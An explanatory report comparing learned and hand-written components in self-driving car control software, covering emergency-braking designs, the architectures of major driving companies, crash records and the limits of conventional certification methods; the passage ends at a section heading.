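# Learned and Hand-Written Components in Safety-Critical Control Systems

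## What control software does, and what it means to learn it or write it

Control software turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its steering, brakes, engines or wing surfaces. In cars and aircraft it is safety-critical, meaning its failure can kill or injure people. Engineers used to write nearly all of it by hand, as code, equations and tables that a colleague could read and trace to a requirement. A written component is a part made this way. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data or on simulated experience. Engineers choose the data, the training method and the general shape of the program, but nobody writes down the steps that lead from a camera image to a decision.

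Researchers have tried learned control since the 1980s. In 1989 a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle along roads from camera and laser input, as Kapse (2026) recounts in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. For a long time, though, the field mostly relied on hand-written software. Stanley, the driverless car that won a US desert race in 2005, ran around thirty separate software modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). Hand-written rules cannot cover every driving situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, call the space of possible situations effectively unbounded, and describe engineers spending years on rules for rare cases that human drivers handle intuitively.

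### Seven parts, followed through one crossing

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing with no traffic lights, and a person is standing at the kerb. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example of how software handles this situation, because anyone can read its design and its default version is still rule-based.

Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser distance) measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as a person 40 metres ahead at the right-hand kerb. Perception is often learned even in systems that count as hand-written. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* notes that many perception modules in the rule-based version already use trained models. Prediction then forecasts whether the person will step out or wait over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed. Under Autoware's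 written rules for a pedestrian crossing, the car stops once if anyone is on it, however fast they are walking, and waits a few seconds before going on. The Autoware module behind this behaviour compares how long the car and the pedestrian each need to reach the point where their paths meet, and the car yields if the times are close. Low-level control carries out the plan by comparing the planned speed with the measured speed many times a second and adjusting the brakes to reduce the difference.

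Three more parts monitor these four or record what they do. Limits and runtime checks test each proposed action and block, alter or replace unsafe ones. Autoware's developers have written checks that reject any path that exceeds the vehicle's limits, crosses a forbidden boundary or breaks the crossing rules, though release 2.0.0 does not launch them. Fallback and mode switching select the active controller. If the main controller fails or produces an unsafe plan, a simpler one takes over, perhaps only to stop the car. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists separate packages for these emergency manoeuvres and for switching between redundant systems. Logging stores what the sensors measured and what the software commanded. Investigators need those records after a crash, and developers use them for training. For example, Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a recorder that selects interesting events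 and uploads them.

### One braking decision, built twice

The decision to brake for the pedestrian is small enough to build both ways. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* documents a written version. Ten times a second the module predicts the strip of road that the car is about to cover, finds the nearest obstacle inside the strip, and calculates a distance:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

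Here $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the time before it starts to slow, $a$ its deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. If the obstacle is nearer than $d$, the module signals an emergency stop. The full formula also has a term for the obstacle's motion along the road, which is zero for someone walking straight across. By default, $t$ is 1 second, $a$ is 3 m/s² and $m$ is 2 metres. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres before it starts to slow and 32.2 metres while braking, so $d$ is about 48 metres.

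Anyone who reads the settings can also see that, by default, the strip covers at most the next 1.5 seconds of travel, or about 21 metres at 50 km/h. A pedestrian in the road 40 metres ahead is nearer than the threshold but outside the strip, so the module does nothing until the gap has roughly halved. Lengthening the strip means changing a few numbers, but according to the documentation, a longer strip causes more unnecessary stops.

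The US standard FMVSS No. 127 requires all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that also works for pedestrians (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but the government was preparing an amendment in March 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

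*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) gives the same decision to a small neural network. Its input is 15 numbers, consisting of the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position (two coordinates) at each of the last five time steps. These pass through five layers of 50 to 100 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, scaled down if it is negative. The network outputs one number for each of four possible actions (no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s²), and the car takes the action with the highest number. The layer sizes imply about 23,000 weights, which together determine when the car brakes, but no single weight represents a reaction time or a safety margin.

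Training sets the weights, and there are two main ways to do it. One is imitation learning, in which the examples come from human drivers. Each example would pair the fifteen numbers with what a driver did with the brake at that moment. The training program measures the gap between the network's output and the driver's action, works out whether a small increase in each weight would widen or narrow that gap, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows it. After enough examples, the network brakes roughly when people brake. It also picks up their bad habits, such as not stopping at stop signs. A subtler problem is that good drivers rarely arrive at a crossing too fast, so their data contain few examples of how to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as a result, one small error takes the car into situations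 that are rare in the training data, where it makes further errors.

Chae and colleagues used the other method, reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and receives a score. Their score for each tenth of a second was

$$r = -(0.001\,x^2 + 0.1)\,\Delta v - (0.01\,v^2 + 100)\,C$$

where $x$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, $\Delta v$ the speed that the car sheds in that step, and $C$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The part with $x$ makes it expensive to brake for someone far away. The part with $C$ punishes hitting them. The network's four outputs are estimates of the total future score for each action, and training adjusts the weights until each estimate matches the score just received plus the best estimate for the next moment, slightly discounted.

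People still write the score, and its numbers matter. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty grow with speed so that the car would slow down even before a crash it could not avoid. But if speeds are in metres per second, as in the rest of their set-up, the penalty is about 102 points for a collision at 50 km/h and about 100 for one at walking pace, which is a weak incentive to slow down.

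Collisions were also so rare in the simulated runs that training never settled. The team fixed this by storing the collision moments separately and mixing ten of them into every batch of 32 ordinary ones, after which training settled within about 2,000 runs. They then tested the network on 10,000 simulated crossings for each of several warning times. The car hit nobody when the pedestrian stepped out more than 1.5 seconds ahead of it, and it never stopped for someone who stayed at the kerb. Shorter warnings led to some collisions, which Chae and colleagues attribute to the car going too fast for even full braking to stop it in time. These results are good, but the simulation was easy. The road was straight, there was one pedestrian, and the simulator supplied the pedestrian's position almost exactly, so the test did not involve perception.

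Developers of full driving systems commonly use imitation learning to train a system to drive competently in ordinary conditions, then reinforcement learning to improve how it handles rare and dangerous cases.

### What "end-to-end" means

In a real car, the braking network would depend on a perception network, and engineers could train the two separately. They would train the perception network to draw boxes around pedestrians that match boxes drawn by people, then train the braking network on those boxes. In end-to-end training, the error signal passes through every stage from sensors to driving decision, so if the car brakes late, training adjusts the weights of both networks. This can teach the perception network to pass on whatever helps the braking decision, including details that a box leaves out, such as that a pedestrian has just turned her head towards the road.

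End-to-end training doesn't require getting rid of modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Guan and colleagues find the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many systems with that label keep maps, lists of objects and forecasts inside them. Autoware's roadmap puts end-to-end training and the removal of modules in separate steps. In one step, learned perception and learned planning can train together but keep an interface that engineers can inspect. In a later step, a single network drives with no traffic-light or lane detector, and Autoware expects it to be harder to debug and validate.

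An "end-to-end" system may or may not let engineers check, after a near miss, whether perception had detected the pedestrian. Dividing the system into modules doesn't guarantee that they can. If training also determines the format of the data passed between modules, an engineer who inspects that data may find a long list of numbers instead of a bounding box around the pedestrian.

### Performing, specifying, verifying, repairing

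People who argue about learned and written components often want different things from them, and the two braking systems help to keep these apart.

Performance is how well a component does its job in the situations it meets. Trials measure it, and it is usually the strongest argument for learned components.

A component can be specified if someone can state precisely what it must do for every permitted input. This depends more on the task than on how engineers built the component. "Brake if the obstacle is nearer than $d$" could specify the network as well as the rule, because both take a few numbers as input. Nobody can specify "find every pedestrian in this image" in this way, because there is no known formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which presents the conclusions of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives a car never exceeding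 the speed limit as an example of a precise requirement and "bad things do not happen" as an example of an imprecise one.

Verification checks whether the component meets its specification. Formal verification, the strictest kind, uses a mathematical proof that covers all inputs in a stated range. Ten thousand successful crossings are not a proof, since the next one may fail. The proof is short for the written distance check, but for 23,000 weights it takes special software, and the workshop participants reported that such tools have serious trouble with scale. Long, tangled hand-written programs are also hard to prove correct. Even a valid proof doesn't show that the specification is adequate. A car that provably brakes at 48 metres will still hit the pedestrian on ice, where it can't decelerate at 3 m/s².

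Hand-written and learned components also differ in how easily engineers can read and repair them. Anyone can see the catch in Autoware's settings by comparing a few numbers, and changing those numbers affects only what depends on them. When Chae and colleagues found that their network was not learning to avoid collisions reliably, they had to change what it trained on. Retraining can change every weight, so a careful engineer would have to retest all of the network's behaviour, including the parts that worked before.

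### Three positions

Some people would have control software learn nearly everything. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) is an early statement of this view, made about software in general. Karpathy described a network's weights as a new kind of code that training compiles from a dataset, and said that programmers repair it by adding examples of the cases it gets wrong. He also pointed out that a typical network does the same amount of computation on every pass and can't fall into an infinite loop, which is useful in a brake controller that has to meet a deadline. He acknowledged that developers may have to choose between a model that they understand and that is right 90% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time but that they can't explain. That choice is easy for photo search, but for brakes it depends on which errors make up the last 1%. Karpathy expected the approach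 to spread where repeated evaluation is possible and easy, and it is much easier to test a model repeatedly on labelled photographs than on fatal accidents.

Other designers would use a learned main controller and check its output separately. In the final step of Autoware's roadmap, a learned driver proposes a path, and a "safety guardian" compares it with what separate safety modules have detected. These modules use lidar and radar if the main driver relies on cameras. This approach is appealing because the strictest requirements for proof and readability apply to a small component, which engineers can write by hand. Much then depends on how the check detects pedestrians. If it uses the same cameras and perception network as the driver, it will miss the same people. If it has its own sensors, it may detect them, but it may also brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

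The most cautious position confines learning to less critical functions, such as comfort settings, maintenance forecasts or advice that a human can ignore, and keeps written code wherever a failure could kill someone. In its support, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* says that fixed rules and clearly defined interfaces make a system behave predictably within its established capabilities. Autoware also acknowledges that the traditional design can be robust in a restricted operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which a system is meant to work. But this position is difficult to maintain for perception, because trained networks overtook hand-engineered image recognition years ago, and even Autoware's rule-based version uses learned detectors. A car that has to recognise a child at the kerb probably needs such detectors, unlike an autopilot that works from airspeed, altitude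 and attitude.

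## What self-driving companies have handed to neural networks and what they have kept apart

Tesla, Wayve, Waymo, Nvidia, Mobileye and General Motors (GM) all use neural networks for perception, and at least five of the six also let a network propose where the car should go. They differ mainly in what they put around that network. Tesla and Wayve promote a single network that takes in sensor data and produces driving actions. The other four keep some intermediate results readable, a second component that can overrule the network, or both. Most of what outsiders know about these designs comes from the companies, whose accounts help sell their products.

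### Tesla and Wayve: a single network

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and navigates while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Version 11 had explicit code for situations such as roundabouts. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 and said that "basically none" of the older version's more than 300,000 lines of C++ remained, as Kothari reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (2023). When customers received version 12 in 2024, Tesla repeated the figure in the release notes but applied it only to "the city-streets driving stack", according to Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*.

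Tesla kept highway driving on hand-written software for longer. It moved highway driving to a neural network at the end of September 2024, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving*. Few cars had the change before November, when Electrek reported a wider release to newer vehicles. Cars with an older computer got it in version 12.6. The release notes, on Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)*, also list a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking". The word "tracking" implies that some component still follows a path or speed chosen upstream, so Tesla may have kept a separate low-level controller. Tesla didn't explain in the notes what this controller does or whether it is learned.

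Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that separate modules were easier to debug, but that the company moved away from them because "codifying human values is really difficult". In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car approaching an occupied crossing can brake early and gently or late and hard. Both avoid the pedestrian, and which one people prefer depends on the speed and the situation. In another, a large puddle covers the car's lane and the oncoming lane is empty. A hand-written planner would need one number for how bad it is to drive through the puddle and another for the risk of crossing the centre line, and the second would have to change with visibility. Tesla's network learned the trade-off from human driving. In other clips, the car waited for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road and drove around geese that had settled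 in its way.

Elluswamy also called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined". Suppose a perception module gives a 60% probability that a dark shape at the kerb is a person. A plain list of detected objects can only include the person or leave them out. If the module also passes on the probability, somebody has to write rules for how the planner uses it. Inside one network, the uncertainty can affect the braking decision without anyone designing a format for it. Finally, Elluswamy said, as Karpathy had, that a network's computing time is predictable.

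These arguments are strongest for planning, where several actions are often acceptable and people have preferences among them. They are weaker for limits such as a ban on driving into an occupied crossing, which depends little on preference and can be written as a rule. A less drastic solution to the interface problem is to send the planner detailed learned information alongside a readable list of objects, as Waymo and GM do.

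Tesla's approach has its own difficulties, several of which Elluswamy (2026) described in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. The network must turn about two billion tokens (small units of data) from 30 seconds of video and other inputs into roughly two, the next steering and the next acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a coincidence. Elluswamy's example is a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla's main remedy is more and better-chosen data. Its cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and explicit triggers and small neural networks pick out the rare events worth training on. For debugging, engineers can make the driving network also output objects, road edges and traffic lights. But Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary,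 so correctly detecting a pedestrian doesn't prove that the car braked because of the pedestrian.

Some safeguards remain around the network. Each car has two chips that run copies of the same networks and cross-check each other, and either chip can drive if the other fails. This protects well against a broken chip but poorly against a bad decision, which both copies would probably make. In the supervised product, the main fallback is the human driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, its case for an exemption from European rules, describes a monitor that warns inattentive drivers and eventually slows the car to a stop. It also reports how often automatic emergency braking activates while FSD is driving, so that function evidently still operates alongside the network, though Tesla doesn't specify whether it is hand-written or learned.

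The British startup Wayve has argued since its founding in 2017 that one neural network should handle driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that he pitched this approach against the standard practice of dividing driving into perception, planning, mapping and control and largely hand-engineering each part. Wayve claims that a network with general driving skill adapts more easily to new cities. Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple methods given more data and computing power have tended to beat methods that rely heavily on human design.

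Even so, Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram of its system contains a "safety expert sub-system". In 2024 Wayve wrote about an "Emergency Reflex" that it trained with simulation and could supply with extra sensor data, which sounds like a specialized learned component. Neither Wayve nor Tesla gains much by drawing attention to modules. Optimism about FSD has raised Tesla's share price, and Elluswamy told the 2026 audience that anyone without a Tesla should buy one. Wayve raised $1 billion in a round it announced as funding for "foundation models for autonomy".

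### Waymo: learned modules and a separate check

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. In December 2025 it published *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which describes three learned modules.

The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. This module handles urgent situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A separate vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, a car relying on geometry alone might drive past, but the vision-language model can prompt it to turn around. The world decoder uses the output of both modules to predict what other road users will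 do, draw a map, and generate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point.

Waymo trains all three modules end-to-end. It trains large versions first, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, because the large ones can't run fast enough in a car. A learned "critic" also searches driving logs for mistakes, which Waymo uses to make new training examples.

Waymo tried something closer to a single network in a research prototype called EMMA. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's researchers found EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and needed too much computing power. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems fell short of Waymo's "safety bar" for a fleet of its size. The interview contains no test results to support this. Modules do let Waymo's engineers test the encoder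 by comparing its list of objects with those known to be in a scene.

A separate validation layer in the car then examines every trajectory the driving model proposes. In August 2026, Waymo wrote in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that the layer checks proposals against fixed physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also called the layer "AI-based" and said it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

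A separate safety check can be learned rather than hand-written. Applying even a fixed traffic law takes judgement. To enforce a rule about yielding at a crossing, the checking layer has to decide whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, and a neural network may be better at that than a formula. Keeping a learned check separate doesn't by itself make it provable or readable, but engineers can still test it on its own and train it for a different purpose from the driving system, which should make the two less likely to fail together.

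How much the layer reduces the risk depends on where it gets its information. Waymo calls it independent, but it may share some of the driver's blind spots. According to the 2025 description, the foundation model's lists of objects help with safety validation in the car, and the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo hasn't specified in either description which sensors or networks only the layer uses.

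Waymo also has a commercial reason to insist on such layers. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends to the industry and to regulators favour a company with a long head start in testing.

### Nvidia: two drivers and an evaluator

Nvidia sells driving software and computers to carmakers. Its first complete driving system runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA under human supervision. The car runs two driving programs, or stacks, at the same time. Nvidia assigns the core driving to an end-to-end learned stack, and a "classical" stack adds redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, Nvidia describes the classical stack as safety-certified perception and planning.

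Marco Pavone, Nvidia's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, gave a reason for the second stack when Nvidia launched its Halos safety system. He said that driving systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers show that each part meets its specification and that the parts fit together, then draw a conclusion about the whole. This method requires separate parts, which the classical stack still has and one large network lacks.

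The car then picks the safer and more comfortable of the two proposed paths, which is usually the learned stack's, according to Nvidia vice president Sarah Tariq in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the most specific description, *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy* by the software contractor Spyrosoft, both stacks propose trajectories, an arbiter selects one, and a mathematically defined limit called the Safety Force Field applies to both.

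The choice between the two stacks' proposals depends on how the evaluator compares safety and comfort. Suppose the learned stack predicts that the pedestrian will wait and proposes to keep going, which is more comfortable, while the classical stack proposes to stop. If the evaluator adds comfort and safety into one score, a large enough gain in comfort could outweigh a small loss of safety. Discarding unsafe paths before comparing comfort would prevent this. Nvidia's descriptions don't make clear which method the evaluator uses, or whether it is itself learned.

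The two stacks may also be less separate than "parallel" suggests. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip and that the car has no lidar. A fault in that chip could disable both stacks, unless other hardware takes over. Nvidia's classical stack may also use trained detectors for perception, as Autoware does, so it isn't necessarily all hand-written.

Nvidia's Alpamayo, a model that produces a trajectory together with written reasoning, is part of the learned stack. In January 2026, Nvidia described it as a large teacher for training smaller models, not as a model to run directly in vehicles (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's product page now describes Alpamayo as "deployed" on the learned stack, which could refer to a smaller model derived from it. Nvidia also benefits commercially from a design that needs two stacks and a large teacher model, because it sells the computers for training,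 simulation and driving.

### Mobileye and GM: "compound AI"

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, calls its design a "compound AI system" that combines end-to-end perception software with other components. The available explanation comes from an investor's forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), so it deserves some caution. According to the post, Mobileye kept its modular architecture and rewrote some modules as end-to-end networks. Ordinary "glue code" still connects the modules, and engineers can add restrictions there. Mobileye's published formula for safe distances could be one such restriction. The approach also suits a supplier that already sells a modular product.

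GM uses the same label for a more tightly integrated system. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes shared encoders that turn sensor data into embeddings. Perception decoders then convert the embeddings into maps and "tracks", human-readable records of objects and their movement. The trajectory generator receives both the readable records and the raw embeddings. Before the car acts, guardrails check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. During training, the training program can also use the readable records to penalise trajectories that hit something or leave the road.

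Agarwal describes a trade-off between the older designs. Modular systems need less data and are easier to test, but they adapt poorly to new places. Pure end-to-end systems adapt well but need enormous amounts of data and are hard to inspect. Putting guardrails around an end-to-end network helps with safety, but in Agarwal's view it leaves engineers unable to see why the network proposed a bad path. This is a fair objection to relying on an output check alone, because a check that blocks a dangerous path at a crossing protects the pedestrian, but developers learn little from it about what to fix.

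GM's design produces a readable record, with entries such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, but a neural network generates those entries and nobody can trace them to a requirement. Because the trajectory generator also receives the embeddings, it may respond to information missing from the record. The guardrails, which Agarwal calls "analytical", are probably the part closest to a hand-written component. Agarwal gives no measurements of how well the design works. GM plans to derive everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars from this one system, so it benefits commercially from a structure it can adapt to different prices and safety requirements.

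### The seven parts compared

"Undisclosed" in this table means that the accounts discussed above leave the matter open.

| Part | Tesla | Wayve | Waymo | Nvidia | Mobileye | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned, plus a "classical" version | Learned | Learned, with readable output |
| Prediction | Learned, within the single network | Learned, within the single network | Learned | Learned; undisclosed in classical stack | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
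| Planning | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned, plus a "classical" version | Undisclosed | Learned |
| Low-level control | Network outputs steering and acceleration; separate controller's role undisclosed | Network outputs steering, according to Axios | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Limits and runtime checks | Emergency braking, method undisclosed | "Safety expert", method undisclosed | Separate and "AI-based" | Evaluator, method undisclosed; mathematical limit, according to Spyrosoft | Restrictions in code, according to a forum post | "Analytical" guardrails |
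| Fallback and mode switching | Human driver, then a controlled stop; second chip | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Classical stack; switching rule undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Logging | Explicit triggers and small networks select clips | Undisclosed | Learned critic reviews logs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Companies describe their perception and planning networks in some detail, and this is where learning is easiest to defend. They disclose much less about low-level control, checks and fallback, where the case for hand-written code is strongest.

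### What the crash records show

Waymo has published the most complete record. According to its safety data hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had about 58, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes with injuries, perhaps because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

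The human baseline consists of crashes reported to police in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, and for the any-injury figure it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo can't adjust for time of day. The baseline covers all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo's cities also get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped.

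An outside study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers judged from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and different judgements would change the result somewhat.

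Tesla's largest body of data comes from supervised driving. The company reports nearly 2 billion FSD miles in 2025. In its European case, Tesla compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, and finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions depending on the type of road, with the smallest advantage on local streets. In 2026 Elluswamy said FSD was twice as safe as manual driving. Using other Teslas as the baseline avoids comparing new cars with old ones, but Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may choose to use FSD mainly when the road is easy. Tesla also credits part of the result to drivers who take over in time, so the figures measure the driver and the network together.

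In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised further objections to Tesla's public safety claims. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, uses 30 seconds. Tesla's shorter window can exclude crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel shortly before impact. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. The senators also complained that Tesla compared its cars with the older national fleet, but that objection applies to its advertising and not to the European comparison.

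The early record of Tesla's robotaxis looks much worse, but it is easy to misread. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. It concluded that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers of Teslas, for whom it gave a rate of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and eight times as often as Americans in general, for whom it gave a rate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

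The figure of eight times is probably too high. The 500,000-mile baseline looks like total miles divided by total crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle crashes more often than that. The safety hub gives a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles, which would reduce the figure to about five times. The police-reported baseline also leaves out most small bumps. IIHS judged that only 22% of the crashes it examined from several robotaxi operators were worth reporting to police. Applied to Tesla, that share would leave about three crashes, or roughly 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate. Tesla's true share may be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025. With so few crashes, the data are consistent with anything from an ordinary human crash rate to one several times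 higher. The service also began with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, so the monitor may have prevented some crashes.

More recently, Tesla's filing for mid-June to mid-July 2026 listed two robotaxi incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). This is encouraging, but a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. IIHS found that Waymo was the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. The IIHS data include 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the robotaxi company that GM owned, but without Cruise's driverless mileage we can't tell whether 50 is many or few. There is no comparable public record for Wayve, Mobileye or Nvidia's Mercedes system.

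### Why a fleet total can't credit one component

Waymo's record is good evidence that a system made mostly of learned components can drive more safely than people in the places where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about which component made the difference. Waymo has lidar, radar, detailed maps, selected cities and a validation layer, while Tesla's supervised fleet has cameras, far more varied roads and a human ready to brake. If the two fleets have different crash rates per mile, any of these factors could be responsible. Waymo itself credits several of them. Thirumalai told Axios that the cars could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar than without any one of them, and Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable".

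The totals also combine different software. Waymo moved over the years from many specialised models to a few large ones, but its hub reports crash rates by city and crash type, not by software version. It also compares the cars only with human drivers. A car that crashes 82% less often than people could still crash more or less often than the same car with a hand-written planner, and no one has tested that version over a comparable 271 million miles.

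To measure one part's contribution, developers would have to change that part and leave everything else alone. For the validation layer, they could replay the trajectories it rejected and estimate how many would have ended in a crash, but Waymo's descriptions don't even include the number of rejections. Existing fleet records are evidence about the combined performance of perception, prediction and planning, along with any accompanying checks and human help. They provide almost no evidence about low-level control or fallback separately.

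Tesla's highway change comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, since the company replaced its hand-written planner with a neural network in cars that were already on the road. Data that drivers submitted to a tracking website show 85 highway miles between critical interventions for the builds of version 12.5 and 724 for version 13.2. Musk presented this as exponential improvement, but Hetzner explains that the 12.5 figure mixes builds from before and after the change, and that progress looks much steadier when only the later builds are counted. That pattern would fit a real gain from replacing the hand-written planner. In the city, where both versions already used a network, the distance rose only from 21 to 40 miles. But version 13.2 ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, volunteers decided what counted as critical, and the training data had also changed.

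## What testing and requirements can establish for learned and written parts

Crash records measure a whole driving system, and only after it is on the road. Before release, engineers have to judge the parts one at a time. For hand-written software, they rely mainly on two methods, neither of which transfers well to a neural network. They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and they check that their tests have exercised all of that code.

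### Tracing and coverage

Autoware's emergency braking module shows how the conventional method works. A safety engineer starts with a hazard, such as hitting a person in the road, and derives a requirement: signal an emergency stop if the obstacle is nearer than $d$. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the obstacle's distance with $d$. A reviewer can then check that every requirement is implemented in code, and that every line of code serves a requirement, which exposes any leftover functions.

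Coverage is the share of the code that the tests have exercised. The comparison in the braking module has two outcomes, or branches, and full branch coverage needs at least one test for each. A tester trying to write those tests would find that, with the default settings, the strip of road the module searches is shorter than $d$ at every speed, unless the obstacle is moving along the road. So no test with a standing pedestrian can reach the branch for an obstacle that is far enough away. The tester would then have to find out whether the strip is too short or the comparison is unnecessary in this case.

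Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can link a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Test coverage also stops being informative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. For example, one simulated crossing uses all 23,000 or so weights in Chae and colleagues' braking network, so that single test gives 100% coverage even if the car hits the pedestrian.

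A tester could use a stricter measure that counts two branches in each unit of that network, since each unit treats negative sums differently from positive ones. But the network has at least 250 units, and 250 units allow up to $2^{250}$ combinations of branches, a number with 76 digits. Covering both branches of each unit separately is feasible, but it wouldn't reveal a missing requirement, since no unit has a requirement of its own. In 2025 *Science of Safe AI* still listed the lack of adequate coverage metrics among the weaknesses of testing.

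*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how many conventional software development techniques still work for learned components. ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in car electronics and software. Its software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components. About 40% of those 34 make no sense for a learned component. One example is the rule against using the same variable name twice, which keeps code readable but has no counterpart in a set of weights. Other techniques carry over unchanged, including testing at the edges of the input range and injecting faults, which for a network can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random. However, most of the strongly recommended techniques that carry over apply at the standard's lower risk grades.

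Retraining makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that two networks with similar behaviour can have very different weights.

### Requirements that nobody can complete

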